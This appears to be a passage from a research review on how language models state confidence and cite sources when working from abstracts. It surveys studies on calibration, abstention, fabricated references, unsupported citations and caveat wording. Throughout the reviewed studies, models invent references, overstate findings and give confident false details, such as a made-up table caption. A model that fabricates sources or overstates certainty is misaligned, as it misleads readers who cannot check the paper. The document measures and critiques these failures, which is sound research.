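The first NOVA rule seems wrong for research literature. Suppose two small trials found that a drug works and a large new one finds that it doesn't. A model trained before the new trial may remember only the favourable results. If it is given all three abstracts and follows the rule, it will set them aside and answer from memory that the drug works. A careful reader would compare the size and design of the trials and say that their results conflict.

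Answering from memory is also a poor alternative to using retrieved text, because models retain little information about ordinary papers, as Thelwall found. In the NOVA experiments, models were on average worse calibrated when they answered from memory alone than when they had real search results.

Liu and colleagues accept that a contradictory passage may be right and the model's memory out of date. They aim to avoid high confidence when the evidence is unreliable, even if the model doesn't find the right answer. They add that the fallback doesn't hurt accuracy, but the figures they cite are averages over all kinds of passages. In those averages, accuracy rose by one to two points for three models and fell by about five for Llama.

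I expect most of the benefit to come from lowering confidence rather than from consulting memory. In one example, the passages named three different home planets for a character in *The Simpsons*. Before training, Llama picked a wrong one and gave 80% confidence. After training, it identified the conflict and gave 10%. A model could lower its confidence this way and still base its answer on the passages, but none of the experiments included a rule requiring that.

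### Confidence in judgements about abstracts

For a systematic review, researchers read thousands of abstracts to decide which papers to read in full. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) had models make these decisions for two psychiatric reviews, one with 821 abstracts and one with 7,741, and state their confidence in each decision. They also tested pairs, in which a second model saw the first one's decision before making its own, and averaged the two models' confidence figures. The table gives the ECE, counting a decision as correct if it matches whether human reviewers sent the paper to full-text reading.

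| Model or pair | Smaller review | Larger review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4 Fast, then GPT-5 nano | 0.10–0.12 | 0.05–0.08 |

Averaging the figures from two cheap models reduced the error to roughly that of GPT-5 alone. Averaging probably helps because it pulls extreme figures toward the middle when the models disagree.

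Even the good calibration scores need careful interpretation, because reviewers rejected 91.5% of the abstracts in the larger review. A model could reject every abstract, always state 91% confidence, and be almost perfectly calibrated. GPT-5 was 92% accurate, but it rejected 34 of the 71 studies that ended up in the review.

The reported ECE figures are also inconsistent. When Godhwani and Benrimoh scored the same GPT-5 decisions against the final list of included studies, accuracy rose to 97% but ECE increased from 0.06 to 0.43. The correct answer had changed for only 588 abstracts, or 7.6% of the total, which can't change ECE by more than 0.076. At least one of the two ECE figures must come from different data or a different calculation, so the size of the gain from pairing is uncertain too.

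### Declining to answer

A confidence score is most useful if a system can withhold its least certain answers. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested this in *Knowing When Not to Answer* on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence sentences, and PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical abstracts.

The confidence in this study doesn't come from the language model. The model only splits the claim or question into conditions and marks the critical ones. A separate, fixed program then scores how strongly the evidence supports each condition ($s^{\text{ent}}$) and how strongly it contradicts it ($s^{\text{con}}$). Fixed rules turn the scores into a verdict, and the confidence is the largest difference among the critical conditions:

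$$\text{conf} = \max_i \left|s_i^{\text{ent}} - s_i^{\text{con}}\right|$$

The table shows the share of wrong answers among those the system gave, both when it answered every question and when it withheld the 10% or 20% of answers it was least confident in.

| Test and model | Answers all | Withholds 10% | Withholds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, GPT-5.2 | 60.5% | 55.9% | 50.6% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |
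| PubMedQA, GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| PubMedQA, Flan-T5 | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |

Withholding answers helped on SciFact, but on PubMedQA, the test that uses whole abstracts, it made the remaining answers slightly worse for all six models. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that withholding answers often halved the error rate. On PubMedQA, however, the error fell only after the system withheld far more than a fifth of its answers.

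The formula may be partly responsible, because clear evidence on one condition is enough for high confidence. Suppose the question is whether a drug reduces relapses in people over 65. If the abstract says that the drug reduces relapses but doesn't mention age, the first condition has strong support and the second has none. Under the PubMedQA rules, the system still answers "yes" with high confidence, although the missing evidence on age should have made it abstain.

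Abdaljalil and colleagues also conclude that the choice of model matters less than the decision to abstain. That conclusion was almost inevitable on SciFact, where the same program and rules produced every verdict and all six models scored within a point of each other.

### Larger and newer models

The NOVA results come from Wikipedia questions with short answers and from small models that were already dated in 2026. Liu and colleagues didn't test larger models or biomedical text. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to how far off a current commercial model's confidence would be when it answers from an abstract.

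Developers could fill this gap but mostly don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

Independent tests suggest that the best models are much better calibrated than small ones, at least without retrieved text. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. ECE was about 0.07 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 0.344 for the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Within each family and generation, the larger model had the better Brier score.

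A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. On these, the stronger models usually stated about 25% confidence, which is correct for a blind guess among four options. So they can lower their confidence when they have no relevant information. An abstract is a harder case because it gives them relevant information that may not be enough to answer the question.

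*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found progress when models judged whether a summary was faithful to its source text. The verdicts of newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models agreed better with their stated confidence than those of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the verdict and the stated confidence come from the same model, and they can both be wrong even when they agree.

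In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models as agents that had to find the evidence themselves. The models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, working from a folder that held either only the documents needed for the answer or many more. All six were less accurate with the larger folder, by 4 to 18 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol got roughly four in five answers right, but its stated confidence stayed near 98% in both conditions.

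This was a small test by one author at a company, and an audit found that some of its conclusions depended on how the answers were graded. The documents also contained the answers, which abstracts often lack. None of these tests gave a leading model an abstract without the answer and asked how sure it was.

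## Invented references and citations that do not support the claim

Few answers about research include a confidence figure, but many include references, which suggest that the reader could check the evidence. Suppose a model writes that a drug halves relapses and cites a trial. The trial may not exist, or it may have measured pain instead of relapses. Or it may have found half as many relapses, but in 60 patients over three months, with a warning from the investigators that larger trials need to confirm the result. In this last case the reference is correct and the paper supports the claim, but the answer states it too strongly.

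Thelwall calls this kind of overstatement a weak hallucination. The term links overstatement to a problem users have already heard of, and makes it clear that an answer can mislead even if it contains no false facts. But a hallucination usually has no source, whereas an overstated claim may be copied faithfully from the abstract, in which case the overstatement was already there. "Weak" also describes how far the answer departs from the facts, not how much harm it does. Searching for the title will usually expose an invented trial, but a reader who looks up an overstated one will find a real paper that seems to support the claim.

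Checkers differ on whether an overstated claim counts as unsupported. If a paper reports that a drug may reduce relapses and a model cites it for the claim that the drug does reduce them, a strict checker will call the claim unsupported and a lenient one will pass it. Counts of unsupported citations can therefore include overstatements.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, instead divides the problem into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. Even if an answer described a small trial perfectly, the trial could be inadequate because it would be too little evidence to base a treatment on.

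### References from memory

A model without search has to produce references from what it retains of its training text, and early models often invented them. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 invented 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%.

Fabrication rates still vary widely among newer models. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 69 passages from biomedical papers, each with one reference removed, and asked them to supply the missing reference. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find its title in any of four indexes. The overall rate was 55.4%, but that average includes some very small models. Ministral 3B had the highest rate (98.4%) and Claude Opus 4.8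 the lowest (10.2%). For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

Claude Opus 4.8's rate is low partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, saying it couldn't supply reliable details. Declining is the right response when a model doesn't know, but the references Opus 4.8 did give were less reliable than those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined. Opus 4.8 fabricated 21.3% of the references it gave, and Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0%.

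The test may also have been unusually hard. In 50 of the 69 passages, Topaz and colleagues removed a fabricated reference that had appeared in print, so there may be no real paper that fits the sentence.

Even when a model names a real paper, other details are often wrong. The table shows three of the better models. A paper counted as real if its title matched an indexed paper and an identifier in the reference led to that paper.

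| Model | Responses naming a real paper | Authors correct, among those | Responses correct in every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

The model typically got the first author right and invented the others. A reader can still find the paper from such a reference. The paper may also support the claim, but Topaz and colleagues did not check this.

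Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models with no search access for references in four fields. The share of references that were hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Claude Haiku 3.5 did better, at 48.8%. Naser's definition of a hallucinated reference is broader than the one Topaz and colleagues used. A reference needed at least 80 points out of 100 to count as real, with up to 60 for the title and up to 20 each for the authors and the year. A real paper cited with the wrong year and only some of the right authors would therefore count as hallucinated.

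In Naser's tests, all ten models invented more references when asked for recent work than when asked for classic work. That makes sense, because famous papers appear many times in training text and new ones rarely or never do. The size of the effect is less certain, because Naser's rates of 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for classic work are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of about 42% that the paper's totals imply.

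The measured hallucination rate can depend on how researchers count citations they couldn't assess. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* covers 500 answers to orthodontic questions. When the researchers counted those citations as hallucinations, 89.8% of the answers contained at least one hallucination. When they left them out, the figure was 74.2%.

Whether models invent references also depends on what the prompt asks for. The models in Naser's study gave no formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026), a smaller experiment with 36 documents, found more invalid references under stricter citation requirements, but more unsupported claims when there were no requirements. Dropping the demand for references may therefore reduce invalid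 references but increase unsupported claims.

### What search changes

Search should make invented references rare, since a system can copy the details of a paper it has found. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, which searches 45 million open-access papers, adds results from two online searches and ranks the passages by relevance. A model then drafts an answer from the best passages, criticises and revises it, and checks the citations.

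Asai and colleagues found that OpenScholar cited about as accurately as human experts, whereas GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its citations. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced that *Nature* had since accepted the work. Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the published version includes the researchers' warning that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

OpenScholar also relies on abstracts for some papers, although it is designed around full text. One of its online searches returns only abstracts. The other returns full text for open-access papers and abstracts for the rest.

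In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers verified all 47 references from another specialised tool, the medical search tool OpenEvidence. DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39 references. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none, but 34 of its 40 citations were general mentions of guidelines, too vague to look up.

General chatbots have a more mixed record with search. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) reports that at least a third of the references GPT-4o gave on economics topics in April 2025 weren't real, even with web search. The model also cited websites such as Investopedia when the prompt asked for published papers.

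Later models rarely invent details when the user names the paper. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for a complete reference to each. The models could search the web, and they fabricated only 1.8% of the fields (such as the year or page numbers). They omitted many more, and only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field.

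The share of correct fields fell from 92.7% for highly cited papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still relied heavily on memory, though poor indexing of the newest papers could also explain some of the drop. When the models revised their references against records from a bibliographic service, the share that were fully correct rose to 78.3%.

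Language models can also invent links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems with search. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The researchers infer that these pages probably never existed, but the archive doesn't cover the whole web.

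They also found a higher rate of such links from "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, than from ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two of these agents. Google's had a rate of 13.3% and supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' links, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the ordinary systems. Three newer models removed most of their dead links when they could check them with a program of only 83 lines.

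### Looking up papers through a chatbot

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PaperAsk*, tested what an ordinary user gets when asking a chatbot about papers. They typed 840 test cases into the web interfaces for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and people checked the responses. In 300 cases, they gave the chatbot the exact titles of three, five or ten computer science papers and asked for their references. All the papers were free on the preprint server arXiv. A query failed if any reference was wrong, incomplete or missing.

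| Papers per query | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% failed | 9% failed | 3% failed |
| 5 | 18% failed | 26% failed | 13% failed |
| 10 | 98% failed | 78% failed | 48% failed |

A longer list has more chances to contain a mistake, but this explains only a small part of the increase. If Gemini handled each paper as reliably in a list of ten as in a list of three, and the errors were independent, the expected failure rate for ten papers would be

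$$1 - 0.97^{10/3} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10%, not 48%. The same calculation gives 27% for GPT-5, which actually failed 78% of the time. The models therefore handled each paper worse when they had more of them to find.

The failure rate also counts refusals and invented references as equally bad. GPT-5 refused 66% of the queries (apparently the ten-paper ones) and returned fewer references than the user had asked for. Gemini always returned the full number, but 35% of its ten-paper responses contained invented identifiers that led to other papers. Gemini has the lower failure rate, yet a user might be better off with GPT-5, because missing references are much easier to notice than false ones. Wu and colleagues trace both behaviours to the search tool, which brought in conflicting details from other websites although the query had specified arXiv.

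In another 140 cases, the models received the title and link of a single paper from one of seven disciplines. They had to give the last sentence of the introduction, the number of figures, the number of tables, and the captions of a figure and a table. As before, one wrong item was enough to fail a case. GPT-5 failed 73% of these cases and Gemini failed 91%.

The most common error was to return text from the abstract instead of the introduction. Wu and colleagues explain that abstracts are easier to reach than the rest of the paper because they often appear in search results. Some of the captions came from other web pages, such as blog posts that paraphrased the paper. GPT-5 answered this task confidently, though it had refused many requests for references. The conference version of "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, has three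 tables, but GPT-5 reported four and quoted a caption for the fourth.

All 140 papers were free to read, so paywalls didn't cause these failures. A model can have access to the full text and still answer from the abstract. GPT-5 could do the task, since it got 88% to 92% of the cases right when Wu and colleagues ran it outside the web interface as an agent with search tools.

They also gave the models links to papers and asked whether each paper supported a claim, for example that it proposes scaling laws for a particular kind of model. The table gives the failure rates for queries with three papers.

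| Model | Web interface with links | Full text supplied directly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 3% |

Wu and colleagues believe that the web versions read the abstract first and often stop there. That is plausible, but the two conditions differed in more than the amount of text. The web versions also retrieved unrequested pages, and some of their failures were refusals or statements that they couldn't find the paper. Giving the models only the abstract directly would have isolated its effect. In the test of DeepSciVerify, where models started from the abstract in both conditions, adding passages from the full text made much less difference.

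### Real sources, unsupported statements

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, a program that checks whether cited sources support a model's medical statements. The researchers applied it to seven models, using 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answer. Doctors' independent assessments supported these results.

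Nearly half of the answers from GPT-4o with web search lacked full support, meaning that they contained at least one unsupported statement. About 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and this figure is a better guide to how far a reader can trust any one sentence.

A statement may be true even if its citation doesn't support it. A model can produce a correct fact from memory and cite a source that doesn't mention it, or quote too little of the right document, as Claude Opus 5 often did when Zhang and colleagues tested it.

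Citations were much more reliable in *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations for Anterior Cruciate Ligament*, a study of questions about knee injuries. Gemini cited 25 articles, and 23 of them supported its statements. In one of the other two cases, it presented a paper's hypothesis (that an extra procedure makes repeat ligament surgery less likely to fail) as an established fact. Orthopaedic abstracts often state the hypothesis under its own heading, so a model could make this mistake after reading only the abstract. According to the study, the cited paper's results supported the claim anyway because the paper did not reject its null hypothesis, but that would normally be a reason to doubt the claim.

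Automated checkers also miss unsupported claims more often than invented sources. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports a test of legal citation checking in which GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web. GPT-5 caught every citation to a non-existent case but only 84% of those that misrepresented what a case contained.

### Invented references in submitted and published papers

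Far fewer invented references reach papers than tests of models alone might suggest, because authors find many references themselves and catch some of the false ones. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and counted those whose titles matched nothing in large catalogues. Typing errors and obscure sources had always left some references unmatched, so they used the rate before language models as a baseline and attributed the later excess to models.

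By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, 0.27% in the journal articles on PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science papers. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Most of the affected papers contained only a few suspect references. Peer review and editing did little to remove them. Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3% of the suspect references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints remained in the published versions. Some of these will be ordinary errors, because the method estimates how many references models invented but can't identify which ones.

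Individual papers can be much worse. In an earlier audit, Topaz and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 references in a paper on urinary-diversion surgery were fabricated. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites an investigation that found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of 300 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR. It also cites GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and counted more than 100 hallucinated citations in published papers from another conference, NeurIPS.

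Citation errors also appear in research about them. The reference list in PaperAsk credits the SourceCheckup paper to "Andrew Deng et al.", but none of its ten authors has that name. PaperAsk also seems to give the range of 50% to 90% as the result for GPT-4o with web search, when the actual figure was just under half. People make such mistakes without language models too, and there is no evidence of how these arose.

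### Whether reading only the abstract is to blame

Abstract-only access doesn't explain invented references. A catalogue of abstracts also lists titles, authors and years, which are most of what a model needs to cite a paper correctly. Paywalled papers usually have a public record too. The models that Topaz and colleagues tested had no catalogue to consult. Giving them one, even without full text, should reduce the number of invented references.

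Unsupported citations differ from invented references because a model that has only the abstract may guess at the rest of the paper. Abstracts often lack the specific detail a paper is cited for, as Wang and colleagues found in biology, so a model could cite the right paper but make up the detail. SourceCheckup's results don't show how often this happens, since an unsupported statement can also come from the model's memory or from a badly chosen source.

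Overstated claims are the hardest of the three failures to notice from the abstract alone. A reader who follows the link to a paywalled paper will find the same overstated claim in the abstract and conclude that the answer was right, but the model relied on that same text, so the match adds no evidence. The abstract causes the overstatement only if the model would have overstated less after reading the whole paper, which the results of Peters and Chin-Yee give reason to doubt.

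## How an answer based on an abstract should state its confidence

If a paper is behind a paywall, most readers depend on the model's answer to tell them how strong the evidence is and how much of the paper the model has read. Developers have published guidance on how their models should express uncertainty, but much less about partly read sources.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". An August update had already added a section called "Be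 clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified what models should do when a question rests on an unsupported premise, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives an example in which a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The approved answer names the typical cause, a drop in blood pressure, but adds that dizziness has many possible causes and describes when to see a doctor. The answer marked as a violation gives only a diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension." Both answers name the same condition, so the main fault in the second is its certainty.

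In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. It also lists habits of good professionals that Claude should share, such as being honest about what they did and didn't do.

None of these passages deals with a source that the model has read only in part. The general rules arguably cover the case, since a model that is truthful about what it does would admit that it had read only 250 words of a long paper. But they leave open whether it should volunteer this every time, and how it should treat an abstract that is worded too confidently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. An abstract that only partly answers a question is one such case.

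### How readers respond to confident answers

How a model words its confidence matters only if readers notice. Belem and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that people rely too much on confident answers.

Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the engine less often and got more questions right. Their accuracy seems to have improved because they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

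Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. Participants saw the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. With the model's default explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, participants gave estimates closer to the model's and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

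Newer work that Belem and colleagues cite, including a 2026 study by Guingrich and colleagues, found that more confident output also changes people's beliefs more. The consequences could be serious in medicine. In one example from Belem and colleagues, a radiology report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of several possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone. The model Qwen3 8B paraphrased this as if the disease were the cause, which could lead a doctor to start treating it too early.

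These results are a good reason for a model to word its confidence carefully, but they don't show how it should describe an abstract. The questions in both experiments had known answers, so the researchers could count how often people were right to trust the model. Research findings often can't be checked this way yet. Neither experiment tested the sentence "I have read only the abstract", which describes the model's source rather than its confidence. A reader might take it as a warning, or as reassurance that the model had consulted a real paper.

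### Copying, discounting or attributing

A model that has read only the abstract could copy the abstract's certainty exactly, lower it by a fixed amount, or attribute the claim to the paper and name what it hasn't read. Three invented abstracts show how these policies differ.

- A trial of home visits for people with heart failure concludes that the visits are effective because patients were more satisfied. The abstract leaves out the trial's main outcome, hospital admissions, which did not change.
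- A study of 30 people concludes that a diet may lower blood pressure, and warns that the sample was small.
- A mathematics paper announces a proof that five colours are enough to colour every network of a certain kind so that no two linked points match.

Suppose we could measure, as percentages, how confident each abstract sounds and how much confidence the evidence warrants. The table compares copying the abstract's confidence with always subtracting 20 percentage points from it.

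| Abstract | Sounds | Warranted | Gap if copied | Gap after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits | 95% | 65% | 30 points | 10 points |
| Diet | 65% | 65% | 0 | 20 points |
| Proof | 98% | 98% | 0 | 20 points |

Repeating the abstract's level of confidence works for the diet study and the proof but is badly wrong for the home-visit study. Lowering the confidence of every abstract helps with the home-visit study, but it understates the diet result, which the researchers had already stated cautiously. Their "may" becomes something like "it is unclear whether", and a reader could conclude that the study found nothing. For the proof, it produces "the theorem is probably true", which is a strange thing to write about a theorem that specialists have checked.

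Whether a fixed cut does more good than harm depends on how many abstracts oversell. Say that a share $s$ of them oversell by $b$ points and the rest are about right. If the model cuts every claim by $d$ points, with $d$ no larger than $b$, the average gap between expressed and warranted certainty is

$$s(b-d) + (1-s)d = sb + (1-2s)d$$

With copying, the average gap is $sb$, so a cut of any size reduces it only if $s$ is greater than one half. Boutron's 58% is above one half, but it covers only trials that missed their main outcome, and a model with that information can report the failure instead of making a fixed cut. Ochodo's 23% for diagnostic tests is well below one half.

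Lowering confidence by the same amount for every abstract can still produce an excellent score on a calibration test. Suppose a hundred abstracts all express 95% confidence, but the findings hold up 65% of the time in forty of them and 95% of the time in the other sixty. Overall, 83% of the findings hold up, so a model that subtracts 12 points from every claim has an expected calibration error of zero. But every answer is now wrong about its own paper, by 18 points in forty cases and 12 in the other sixty. The average error is 14.4 points, compared with 12 if the model had repeated each abstract's confidence. A developer who looked only at the calibration score would choose the fixed reduction, but someone asking about one paper would usually get a more accurate answer if the model repeated the abstract's confidence.

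Attribution can't go in the table because its effect depends on how readers interpret "the authors conclude". But attributing a claim preserves the diet researchers' "may" without adding the model's own doubt. For the home visits, the model can write that the authors call the visits effective but that the abstract gives no figures for hospital admissions. This avoids implying that admissions stayed the same, which the model has no way of knowing. Readers can still see which number to look for and why patient satisfaction isn't enough.

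Attribution alone would help much less here, because readers may take it as an endorsement. If the abstract had included the admissions result, the model should also have reported that the result didn't support the conclusion. It is more likely to detect this if it checks for spin before answering.

When an abstract reports a mathematical proof, the answer shouldn't list sample size or side effects as missing, because a theorem has neither. The model hasn't read the argument and may not have seen the theorem's exact conditions. Its confidence should depend on whether anyone has checked the proof. If, according to the abstract, a proof-checking program such as Lean has verified it, the model can state the theorem without hedging. If the proof is new and nobody has checked it, the model can accurately say that the paper announces a proof, without giving a percentage for its confidence.

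So attribution with a named gap is the best of the three, though it is the hardest for the model. Copying only requires preserving the wording, which models still often fail to do when told to, and a fixed cut only requires arithmetic. To name the right gap, the model has to know what a paper of that kind should contain and which missing part matters to the question.

### Do caveats just become noise?

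One objection to labelling these answers is that people stop reading warnings they see every day. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT already carries a general disclaimer, separate from what the model writes, asking users to check important facts. A notice that appears under every answer can't help users decide which answers to check. If every answer about research ended with "based on the abstract only", that sentence would soon be just as easy to skip.

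Routine caveats can also do harm. Suppose one answer reports that smoking causes lung cancer and another reports that a supplement improved memory in 20 students. If both warn that the model read only the abstract, a reader who takes the warning seriously will doubt both findings. There is little reason to doubt the first, because dozens of other studies support it and the unread pages of one paper will hardly change that.

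A caveat can name what is missing. "The abstract doesn't report side effects" is useful to someone deciding whether to take a drug, and it would be false of an abstract that did report them, so a model can't honestly attach it to every answer. When nothing missing would change the answer, the model can omit the caveat or say briefly that the answer is based on the abstract. Kim and colleagues partly support this approach, since they found that the wording of a caveat affects how people respond. But they compared different ways of saying "unsure", and as far as I know, nobody has compared a general warning with a specific one.

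A specific caveat should also be short, because readers can act on one or two missing items more easily than on eight. Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone made people more confident, so a careful paragraph on everything the model hasn't read might make the answer more persuasive. This is a guess, because the extra text in their experiment was explanation, not warnings.

If the answer depends on a detail missing from the abstract and the full text is free, the model should open the paper and look for it. It should add a caveat only if it can't access the paper or the paper doesn't contain the detail.

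### A worked example

Suppose someone asks whether amber glasses help shift workers sleep, and the model finds this invented abstract:

> Night-shift workers often sleep poorly. We randomly assigned 84 night-shift nurses at one hospital to wear amber glasses on the way home or to travel as usual for six weeks. Nurses who wore the glasses fell asleep 11 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval 2 to 20) and reported better mood. Amber glasses may improve sleep and should be offered to shift workers.

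A poor answer would be:

> Yes. A randomised trial shows that amber glasses help shift workers fall asleep faster and improve their mood, so employers should offer them. AI can make mistakes, so please check important information.

Nothing in it is invented. A better answer would be:

> Amber glasses may help a little. In a trial of 84 night-shift nurses at one hospital, those who wore them on the way home fell asleep about 11 minutes sooner than those who didn't, though the true difference could be as small as 2 minutes. The authors recommend the glasses for shift workers in general, but they tested only nurses. I've read only the abstract, and it doesn't specify whether a device timed their sleep or the nurses estimated it themselves, which matters because they knew they were wearing the glasses.

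The better answer replaces "Yes" with "may" to match how sure the researchers were. "A little" is the model's own judgement, which the reader can check against the figures that follow. The poor answer gives no figures, so the reader can't tell whether it means 11 minutes or an hour.

The better answer also limits the finding to the trial's scope by naming the nurses and the hospital and using the past tense for what happened. It attributes the recommendation to the authors. The poor answer presented it as the model's own advice to employers, even though the abstract contains nothing on cost and gives a figure for only one comparison.

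The answer omits the mood result because the question was about sleep and the abstract gives no numbers for mood. The omission does no harm here, but it would matter if the user had asked about mood or if the result had been unfavorable.

The last change replaces a general warning, which applied to every answer the model gives, with a caveat about a particular weakness. People who know they are getting a treatment may report that it works, and a sleep diary is more open to this than a device. If the user can get the paper, the methods section will show which the trial used. I deliberately left out that the abstract also doesn't identify the trial's main outcome. A reader deciding hospital policy would want to know that, but one caveat is probably enough for someone wondering whether to buy a pair of glasses.

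### Checking the answer with a list of questions

A set of questions written for summaries offers a way to test such answers. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write 30 questions for judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. Six of them, under the heading "Certainty Calibration", ask in essence whether the summary:

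1. presents a tentative claim as definite
2. adds confidence or precision that the source doesn't have, for example with "proves"
3. keeps the size and wording of any probabilities
4. drops hedges such as "may" or "suggests"
5. keeps claims attributed to particular people or studies, without turning them into a consensus
6. turns a preliminary finding into an established fact

The poor answer fails at least four of these six questions. It fails the first, second and fourth because it replaces "may improve" with "Yes" and "shows", and the sixth because it treats one small trial as settling the matter. It does somewhat better on attribution because it mentions a trial, but it repeats the authors' recommendation without crediting them. The better answer passes all six.

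Another question on the longer list, about exaggerating the "strength, scope, or certainty" of a finding, gives a less clear result. The poor answer applies the finding to all shift workers, but so does the last sentence of the abstract. A judge comparing the two could reasonably decide that the answer exaggerated nothing.

The whole list has the same weakness because it tests only whether an answer is faithful to its source. If the researchers had written "Amber glasses improve sleep", a flat "Yes" would have passed the questions about lost hedges, even though the evidence would have been just as weak. To catch an abstract that overstates the evidence, someone has to check the answer against the full paper using the same questions.

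A judge using the list may also mark down a good caveat. The first question is whether the summary contains claims that the source doesn't explicitly support. No sentence in the abstract supports the caveat that it leaves out how the researchers timed sleep, so a strict judge might mark that caveat as unsupported. A developer who uses the list should tell the judge to check such caveats by looking for the missing information in the abstract.

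In Sheth and colleagues' method, a model scores each question from 1 to 10, software averages the scores within each group of six, and a small neural network trained on people's verdicts turns the averages into a final judgement. With the largest Qwen3 model as the judge, the method's accuracy was 74.9% on summaries of news articles in eight languages, with faithful and unfaithful summaries given equal weight. Asking the same model directly for a verdict scored 70.1%.

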